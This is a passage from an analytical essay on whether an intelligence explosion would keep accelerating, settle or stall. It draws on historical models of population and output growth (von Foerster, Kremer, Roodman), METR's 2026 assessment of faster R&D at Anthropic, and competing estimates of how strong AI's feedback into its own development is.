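Fast growth could itself make a collapse more likely, because it leaves less time to react. If it takes six months to notice serious damage and stop growth, an economy growing at 2.3 per cent a year expands by only about 1 per cent in that time, while one that doubles every month expands 64-fold. The danger depends on the kind of limit. An economy that runs on sunlight cannot use more than there is, so it stops growing when it has captured all of it. But it can produce far more pollution or heat than its surroundings can absorb, and then shrink.

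### Stopping far below the limits

An intelligence explosion might never get close to the limits of physics. Forethought leaves human constraints out of its estimates and accepts that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reached those limits. Data centers use far less energy than people could allocate to them. Sharma calculates that humanity's present energy supply could run computers equivalent to about two billion human brains, give or take a factor of ten, and concludes that decisions about how to use energy matter much more today than the supply.

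According to Ord, some discussions of self-improvement neglect this possibility and tacitly assume that an explosion stops only at the limits of intelligence itself. They then predict what the resulting AI would do by treating it as omniscient or perfectly rational. If growth stalled earlier, the system might be far better than people at most research and still make mistakes, overlook good designs or lack whole skills. Two explosions that began from different systems might also end at different levels, in which case the result of one would be a poor guide to the other.

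Even a perfect reasoner would be less powerful than such forecasts assume. It would still need experiments to learn facts it couldn't deduce, and it could lose a game it started at a large enough disadvantage, such as chess without a queen. It would also struggle to predict chaotic systems. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend its useful range by only 20 days.

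All this weakens the best reply to Vinge, which is that a ceiling can be easier to predict than the path towards it. The limits of physics are reliable upper bounds, but growth could stop at many points below them. A forecaster who knew that research efficiency could rise a trillionfold would still not know whether it would rise a thousandfold or a billionfold.

Epoch AI also suggests estimating a lower bound on what advanced AI could do. A forecaster can imagine a billion AI systems, each about as good as the best human experts, and ask whether they could develop a particular technology within a few years. If they could, the same number of more capable systems could too, even though nobody can model how those would think. If they couldn't, people who still expect the technology have to explain which further abilities would make it possible.

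Such engineering forecasts have sometimes worked. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels, unlike gunpowder, could give a rocket the speed it needed. Epoch AI admits that it picked its successful examples, and that a complete list, including failures, might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also gave no date, which most forecasts of growth after an intelligence explosion need.

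## What the history of population and output shows

The history of world population and economic output gives forecasters one record of growth that sped up for thousands of years and then stopped speeding up. It shows how well a super-exponential curve can predict growth and one way such growth can end, although neither population nor output measures AI capability.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

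In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had gathered 24 estimates of world population, covering almost two thousand years, and fitted a curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the formula, N is the number of people in year t. N becomes infinite late in 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. The exact day was a joke. The physicist Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it is von Foerster's birthday. As of early October 2026, that day is still five weeks away.

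On this curve, the population doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed, which corresponds to an exponent p of about 2 in the growth equation. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by only 7 per cent. In most species, crowding makes it harder to survive, so the growth rate falls as numbers rise. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population may be better at protecting itself against nature, and its growth rate may rise.

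| Start of year | Formula, billions | Counted, billions | Growth rate the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2016 | 17 | 7.5 | 9.1% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 26% |

For a third of a century the forecast was good, and if anything too low. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. By 2000 the population was more than a tenth below the formula's figure, and by 2023 the formula gave almost six times the actual population.

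Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). From about 1980, the formula predicted a higher growth rate than the world had ever reached. But the population had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s and 1970s, so it took years to fall below the forecast. Anyone who checked the forecast against the size of the population would have noticed the failure about 25 years after growth began to slow.

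### The loop and how it broke

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the acceleration and tested it on population estimates that go back a million years. He found, as Ord summarises it, that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In his model, a larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use them, so technology improves faster. Better technology produces more food, and the population grows until people are back at subsistence. The larger population then has still more ideas.

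A simplified version has only two ingredients. Let output be

Y = A × P^α

where A is technology, P is population and α is less than 1, because extra people have to share the same land. If population always grows until output per person is back at subsistence, A must be proportional to P^(1 − α). With α = 0.5, for example, technology that is 10 per cent better supports 21 per cent more people. Now suppose that technology improves at the rate g × P, so that each person contributes equally to invention. Population then grows at the rate g × P/(1 − α), which gives

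dP/dt = [g/(1 − α)] × P²

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2. Kremer's estimate from population figures up to 1960 corresponds to a p of about 2.2.

The loop depends on people turning extra output into more children, and they stopped doing so. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. The economist Oded Galor argues that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. If he is right, the technology that had driven the acceleration also ended it by lowering birth rates.

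Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted a change much like this. They wrote that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to little more than two children per family, but they expected this to require a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". Families reduced the birth rate to roughly that level without one. The 1960 equation could not have produced this result, because its growth rate depends only on the number of people and always rises.

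Population could not have followed the hyperbola for much longer anyway. If women of childbearing age make up a quarter of the population and each has a baby every year, the population grows by at most 25 per cent a year. By 2023 the formula implied faster growth than that. Yakovenko suggests a stricter limit, that population has to depart from the hyperbola once the timescale of growth becomes comparable to a human lifespan. A forecaster in 1960 could have worked out a biological limit of this kind, but parents' choices ended the acceleration decades before the limit would have applied.

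### One hyperbola or several

Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that people could have predicted the date of doomsday long before 1960. They said that with the right equation and the population figures of her time, Elizabeth I would have been wrong by only 110 years. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* makes a similar claim about an ancient Egyptian economist.

Yakovenko's newer fit contradicts this. He used population figures from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that growth was close to exponential until about 3000 BC. It then sped up gradually, on a curve that would reach infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the yearly increase became about four times as large, and population moved to a much steeper hyperbola, which would reach infinity in 2030. Population followed this hyperbola until about 2000. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale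 use of fossil fuels.

A forecaster who extended the population curve from before 1700 would have predicted about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the real number. A 1960 forecast based on the newer curve was far too high.

Yakovenko forecasts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The formula he uses to round off the hyperbola is almost symmetrical around its peak, so a steep rise is followed by a similarly steep fall. The data up to 2023 show slower growth but no decline, so they can't be used to estimate how fast the population would fall.

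### A hyperbola with random shocks

Economic output might be a better guide than population, because richer societies can pay for more research even if they have fewer children. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled the annual value of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, which rose from $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion.

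An ordinary hyperbola allows for no accidents, so Roodman added them:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is output, s sets the speed of the feedback, and δ is a steady gain or loss, such as the wearing out of equipment. B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and equals p − 1. Shocks have lasting effects in this model. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early invention speeds up later growth.

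Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which makes p about 1.55. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, Korotayev similarly finds that output followed the square of a hyperbola until the 1970s, which corresponds to a p of 1.5.

Roodman then ran the model forward thousands of times. When the simulations started from the economy of 10,000 BC, output became infinite by 1527 in half of them. In a sample of twenty, this happened by 3000 BC in one and had still not happened by AD 5000 in some others. When the simulations started from 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes that the model is correct, and Roodman does not believe that output will actually become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that growth is unstable, so that output might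 surge, perhaps because of AI, or collapse.

Errors in the ancient data hardly affect the median date. It moved to 2050 when Roodman cut the earliest figures to about a third and later ones by less, and to 2043 when he raised them by the same factors. The choice of what to measure matters far more, since a fit to population alone gives 2175.

The estimated doomsday date also depends heavily on recent data. If Roodman stops the output series in 2000, the median date is 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data makes it sixteen years later, 2047.

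This happened because growth has been too slow for the model. The smooth curve Roodman drew through the data implies growth of about 6.4 per cent a year in 2019. The world economy had actually taken 19 years to double, an average of 3.7 per cent a year. Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and simulating the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, while all four figures since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Because they are grouped together instead, growth seems to have broken from the earlier pattern in the 19th century and again in recent decades.

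Roodman still doesn't dismiss the acceleration, because economic theory explains it more easily than it explains steady growth. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, it can produce twice as much. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples. If it then reinvests the same share of this larger output, each input triples in the next round, and output rises ninefold. Growth stays steady only if something important grows at a fixed rate of its own.

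Population is the usual explanation, as in Jones's model. But population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person grew at a steady 1.7 per cent a year. One possible reason is that a growing share of people worked in research, but that share can't keep rising for ever. So far, world output has kept growing at a fairly steady rate since the acceleration ended.

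### A change of regime

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette studied the same kind of curve in 2001. Roodman quotes their view that singularities never occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare this change to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice. Like Ord, they treat the singular date as a sign that the rules behind the curve must change before then.

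Population fits this description, since the regime had changed by 2000. But the change began in the late 1960s, almost sixty years before von Foerster's date, which leaves a forecaster with a long period of uncertainty. The date is also uncertain. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette tried singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the population data up to 2000. All three gave decent fits with slightly different exponents, equivalent to values of p from 2.14 down to 1.88.

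We also can't infer from a singular date what the new regime will be. It could be a slowdown, a collapse, or growth driven by something new. Roodman shows how easily the outcome can change by adding natural resources to a simulated economy that would otherwise explode. Sunlight slowly renews the resources and production uses them up. They bring the explosion forward by about a thousand years, but the booming economy then exhausts them and output falls to almost nothing.

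### How good the early figures are

All of this assumes that growth accelerated over thousands of years. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) finds very little evidence for that. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the record at least as well as hyperbolic growth throughout. Hanson's sequence of exponentials is a version of this alternative with more transitions.

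Garfinkel calls most of the data from before modern times extremely unreliable. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one source. Roodman uses the same source, a set of population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published estimates rarely differ from each other by more than 30 per cent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because researchers have often copied or adjusted earlier figures.

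The output figures add little independent evidence. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy as well as the population. It uses De Long's figures, as Hanson did, and those depend on population estimates. Roodman rejected De Long's method, but for most dates before 1500 he too assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows incomes falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

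The errors in early population estimates are larger than the difference between Yakovenko's accelerating growth curve and growth at a constant rate. In his figures, population rose from about 4.5 million in 10,000 BC to 580 million in 1693. A constant growth rate of 0.042 per cent a year would produce the same increase. For AD 1, his curve gives about 190 million people and the constant rate about 290 million, but a widely used database puts the margin of error for that date at 75 per cent in either direction. The two curves are furthest apart around 3000 BC, where the constant rate gives about 70 per cent more people, but the margin of error is even wider.

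In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel asked whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1, or p = 2). Roodman is right that any B above 0 leads to a singularity, and his estimate is 0.55. But a single jump in the growth rate would also make growth look faster in larger economies, and so give an estimate of B above 0. Roodman's own finding that 19th-century growth broke with the earlier pattern supports Garfinkel. Karnofsky takes a middle position in *A note on historical economic growth*, where he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

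The early data can't settle the argument, but the lesson for forecasting depends mostly on the last three centuries, for which the data are much better. A hyperbola described population well from about 1700 until late in the 20th century, then failed within a few decades because of a change the equation did not include. A good fit over centuries is therefore weak evidence that the same growth will continue for another fifty years.

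### AI workers in place of births

Falling births cut the link between output and the number of people who have ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could restore it, because an economy can use its output to build more AI workers. They point out that the same theory explains why growth accelerated while people lived near subsistence and why the acceleration ended in the 20th century as population growth slowed. If they are right, AI could add researchers much faster than population growth did.

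Something like the fall in births might also happen with AI. Parents could afford more children than before but chose to spend their wealth in other ways. The owners of AI systems could similarly stop putting their gains into more AI research, because other uses of the chips pay better, voters want to consume more of what the economy produces, or governments intervene. Roodman admits that his model leaves out such decisions, since it assumes that people reinvest their output by the same rules however much their circumstances change.

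Competition makes this less likely for AI than it was for families. A company that stops reinvesting may lose to one that continues. But large families also leave more descendants than small ones, and birth rates still fell across most of the world within two or three generations. Selection had too little time to reverse the trend. Selection could work much faster on AI systems if new generations arrive every few months.

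Ord's minimum generation time would end the acceleration by capping the growth rate without lowering it, as the biological limit on births does. When people chose smaller families, the population growth rate instead fell by half in about fifty years. It had peaked at 2.1 per cent a year, below the maximum of around 3 per cent that Erdil and Besiroglu's account suggests, so world population never had the fast, steady growth that Ord describes.

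## What measurements of AI progress can tell apart

Researchers have only a few years of data on AI progress, compared with centuries of census and tax records, and they still disagree about how to measure it. But the five answers to what comes after an intelligence explosion make different predictions about four quantities that people could track.

| Path | Growth rate of AI capability | Generation time | Returns to research (r) | Economic output |
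|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued exponential | Stays near today's | Roughly constant | Below 1, with more chips making up the difference | Little change |
| Faster than exponential | Keeps rising | Keeps shrinking | Above 1 | Speeds up after a delay |
| New, faster exponential | Rises, then holds steady | Shrinks to a minimum | Near 1, unless something else steadies the gain per round | Speeds up, then settles at a new rate |
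| Slowdown | Falls, perhaps after a burst | Stops shrinking | Falls below 1 | Grows by a few per cent a year |
| Unforecastable | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

If weak links in the economy caused the slowdown, it would appear only in the last column. A bigger difficulty is that early in an explosion, capability would grow faster and faster whether the acceleration was going to continue, settle at a steady rate or fade. Data from that period can show that the old exponential has ended, but not what has replaced it.

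### Anthropic's doubled pace

The best evidence that the old exponential may have ended comes from one company. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of the change is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free access to its models.

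METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express quotes the estimate that this score has risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

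The rate here is in points per year, and these points are logarithmic, like Elo points in chess. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the length of task an AI system can complete. A company that gained 10 points a year would double that length twice a year, and one that gained 19 points would double it almost four times. So a rise in points per year means a rise in the growth rate.

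The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the noise in the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR allows for both explanations and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

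### A jump, a saturated test or a bigger budget

A single jump can look like a faster pace. Suppose a company's score rises by 10 points a year, and then one unusually large model adds 9 points at once. After a year the company has gained 19 points, the same as if its pace had risen to 1.9 times the old one. The two cases would differ only in the second year, when the total gain would reach 29 points after a jump and 38 after a lasting change of pace.

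The released models alone fit this story fairly well, and Mowshowitz accepts that they could support an argument for one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. Three of these unreleased models finished training between July and October, so the case for a lasting change depends heavily on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

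The benchmarks are another weakness, because a few questions can move the score a long way as models approach full marks. If an index converts test results into odds, as such indices often do, going from 98 to 99 per cent correct counts for about as much as going from 50 to 67 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, the first gain depends on one answer and the second on 17. A few faulty questions could therefore make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't, or hide a real acceleration.

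Benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the speed-up might not extend beyond tasks a program or a language model can grade to messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the earlier pace, from 2023 to 2025, could have been unusually slow. However, the estimate could understate future progress if automating more research tasks speeds progress up further.

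The third objection is that the company may simply be spending more. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration. But research also uses people, experiments and AI assistants, and spending on any of these could have grown. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run coding assistants rose 100-fold in six months, according to a company statement quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

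The cost of each unit of progress would help show whether AI progress is accelerating because of a self-sustaining loop or because of rising spending. In a self-sustaining loop, progress speeds up even on a fixed budget, so each point on a progress index gets cheaper. If a company instead doubles its pace by spending four times as much, each point costs twice as much as before, and the acceleration lasts only while the budget keeps growing. Cheaper chips would also lower the cost per point, so a falling cost wouldn't be proof of a loop. Outsiders can't currently apply this test, because there is no published series of AI companies' research spending over time and no good index of what their research inputs cost.

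### How much of the speed-up is AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have been about 1.2 without AI, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.6. METR called the 80 per cent figure very uncertain and thought other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If the figure were right, it would suggest that extra research labour has surprisingly little effect on progress, perhaps because experiments or decisions limit its pace.

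Surveys of this kind have a poor record. In a review of a February risk report from Anthropic, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's own survey of technical workers has similar problems. Respondents estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, compared with 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR (2026) gave reasons to doubt the size of these estimates, though the upward trend is more believable.

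Output is harder to exaggerate than productivity, though it can also mislead. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates what this implies for research. If code is one of two inputs in a Cobb-Douglas formula (the σ = 1 case), with a weight of a third, eight times as much code doubles research output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa reports that every standard economic model he tried gave a gain of more than twofold per researcher. His result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

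Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

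I think the evidence favours some acceleration at Anthropic, caused partly by AI. The evidence on whether that acceleration could continue by itself is much weaker.

### Three estimates of the loop's strength

The pace of AI progress can double because the feedback from AI into its own development is strong, or because the field is rapidly gaining people, money and chips. Three estimates published in September and October 2026 are attempts to isolate the feedback.

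In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham, Cheryl Wu and seven colleagues trace one cycle of the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI improves the algorithms. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which implies returns to research of 1. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the capabilities index. For the next tripling to take the same time without more people or chips, those 7 points must roughly triple research productivity, raising it by about 15 per cent per point.

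They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has added about 9 per cent to research productivity since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points make research a little less than twice as productive, which gives the loop about 60 per cent of the strength required for self-sustaining acceleration. They think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

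The answer depends heavily on the tripling. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all methods together. If I put the tenfold figure into their formula and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, and the loop is already self-sustaining. With the 1.5-fold figure, the loop has only about a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

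Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak, which puts it at 10 to 20 per cent of the threshold. He distrusts benchmarks as a guide to research and prefers OpenAI's records of its own work. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. On tasks of about 15 minutes, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. By comparison, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 per cent of the time on three-hour coding tasks on METR's benchmark. Naam adds that in Anthropic's published figures, AI collaborates on or leads over 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

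In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli sets two conditions for a software intelligence explosion. AI systems must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and the amount of research they do per chip must also rise fast enough. Both are needed because the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and each task AI takes over adds to the work the same chips must do.

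Tadepalli estimates returns for efficiency by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, just above the threshold, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to computing power. His estimate of the capability returns is 3.45, far above the threshold, but the interval of 0.60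 to 8.22 includes values below it.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the six inputs, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion. Efficiency alone fell short in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the input ranges to span the published estimates, and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

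| Estimate | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) | Stage it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | The loop on current data |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 0.6 | The loop since coding agents appeared |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 for the weaker condition | The long run, as AI takes over more research tasks |

Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli disagree less than they seem to. Their figures for the returns to research, 1 and 1.07, are nearly the same. Cunningham and colleagues multiply theirs by how much AI adds to research now, while people still do much of it. Tadepalli calculates how strong the loop will become as the human share shrinks. Both could be right, because the loop could be too weak today but strong enough later.

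Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If the shortage of experiments is as serious as some of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggest, his figures are too high. But he counts AI systems that choose research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, which could make his figures too low.

Naam's evidence challenges the capability condition in particular, because capability returns would be close to zero if the horizon on real research tasks had stopped growing. But seven months of data can't show that it stopped. By Tadepalli's formula, the horizon needs to double only every 15 months to meet the condition. The January-to-July average roughly describes mid-April, about three months before mid-July. In three months, growth at the required pace would have lengthened a 15-minute horizon to about 17 minutes, which is easy to miss. Growth at the benchmark's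 pace would have lengthened it to about 24 minutes, so OpenAI's figures are better evidence against that faster pace. Even this assumes that researchers kept giving the models equally difficult tasks.

### Acceleration that proves less than it seems to

Ord warns that local measurements could not confirm a singularity even if all three estimates had been well above 1, and that a measurement below 1 could not rule one out. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the loop behaves at levels of AI far beyond any that exist, while measurements cover only progress that has already happened.

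Cunningham and colleagues point out that weak links inside AI development could stop a strong feedback loop. They expect temporary "growth spurts", because AI will probably help more with some parts of the work than with others. A low ceiling could have the same effect, since a process that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can only double its efficiency.

The growth rate can also rise without any feedback. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, which makes the growth look super-exponential.

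Suppose one company has revenue of 90 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold, 6.9-fold and 8.6-fold. Neither company's growth rate has risen, and the total can never grow faster than tenfold a year. Anyone who extrapolated the early rise in the combined growth rate would have predicted much faster growth.

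A change in training methods could have a similar effect. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR updated its estimates in January 2026, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which developers had only recently begun to use on a large scale, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing. A company that raises that share from 1 per cent to 50 per cent increases its computing for reinforcement learning 50-fold, on top of any increase from adding chips. After that, raising the share further could at most double it.

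Time horizons could become infinite without a general superintelligence, as Ord warned. Tadepalli justifies the measure with a simple model of Ord's, in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If the failure rate is 4 per cent an hour, the system's time horizon is 17 hours, meaning that it completes tasks of that length half the time. At 3 per cent the horizon is 23 hours, at 2 per cent it is 35 and at 1 per cent it is 69. A steady fall of one percentage point a year would therefore make the horizon grow hyperbolically and become infinite after four years. The system would then never fail at tasks like those in the test, but it might still be unable to judge which research question is worth a year's work.

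### What output and interest rates add

We can't yet tell the paths apart by economic output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These answers fit both a slowdown and the early stage of an explosion whose economic effects arrive late.

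Financial markets might register those effects earlier, because prices depend on what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. Both raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. A standard formula is

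real interest rate = ρ + θ × g

where g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ is people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 10 per cent gives 11 per cent.

Investors who expected AI to kill everyone would also save less, since they would not live to spend the money. In the formula, a 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction adds about 5 percentage points to ρ. A large rise in long-term interest rates could therefore mean that investors expect an economic boom, a catastrophe or a mixture of the two. Government borrowing and investment in data centers can also raise rates.

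Low rates are easier to interpret, but they show only that investors don't expect either outcome soon, and investors may be wrong. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from market rates that investors expected neither outcome within about 30 years. Rates also reflect expected consumption rather than AI capability, so an intelligence explosion would hardly move them if weak links kept it from affecting the economy.

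### The data that would help most

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns whether an explosion is starting, and what would follow is much less well documented. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Beyond those 12 months, there are estimates of distant limits and assumptions about how returns will fall before those limits are reached.

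The most useful number to measure precisely is the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Tadepalli finds that knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. The rest depends on combinations of inputs. None of the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. The estimates he draws on range from about 9 per cent a year, for improvements that work equally well at any scale, to more than a tripling each year, when efficiency is measured by the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance.

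Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much computing they have used to train their models since 2024, which would narrow this range. With a long enough record, researchers could also see how much effort each successive doubling of efficiency had taken, and so whether the returns were falling and how fast. That would be evidence about the size of an explosion as well as its start.

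They also need to know how progress responds to research effort. The cleanest method would be for companies to give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or computing and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to use AI labour instead of extra researchers, and the cheapest would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If most said that more researchers would achieve little without more computing, a software explosion would be less likely to get far on a fixed stock of chips.

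The best evidence for telling a singularity from a faster exponential is the generation time, which runs from when one AI system starts doing research to when a successor it helped to build does the same. Outsiders have almost no data on this. They can't reliably infer it from the dates of Anthropic's three unreleased models, which might suggest a new generation every month or two, because companies can train several models at once and nobody has published which of the three helped to build which. If generation times fell from eight months to four, two and one, the acceleration could still have a long way to go. If they fell from eight months to five, then four, and stayed at four, they would have reached their minimum, and forecasters could start to measure the new growth rate.
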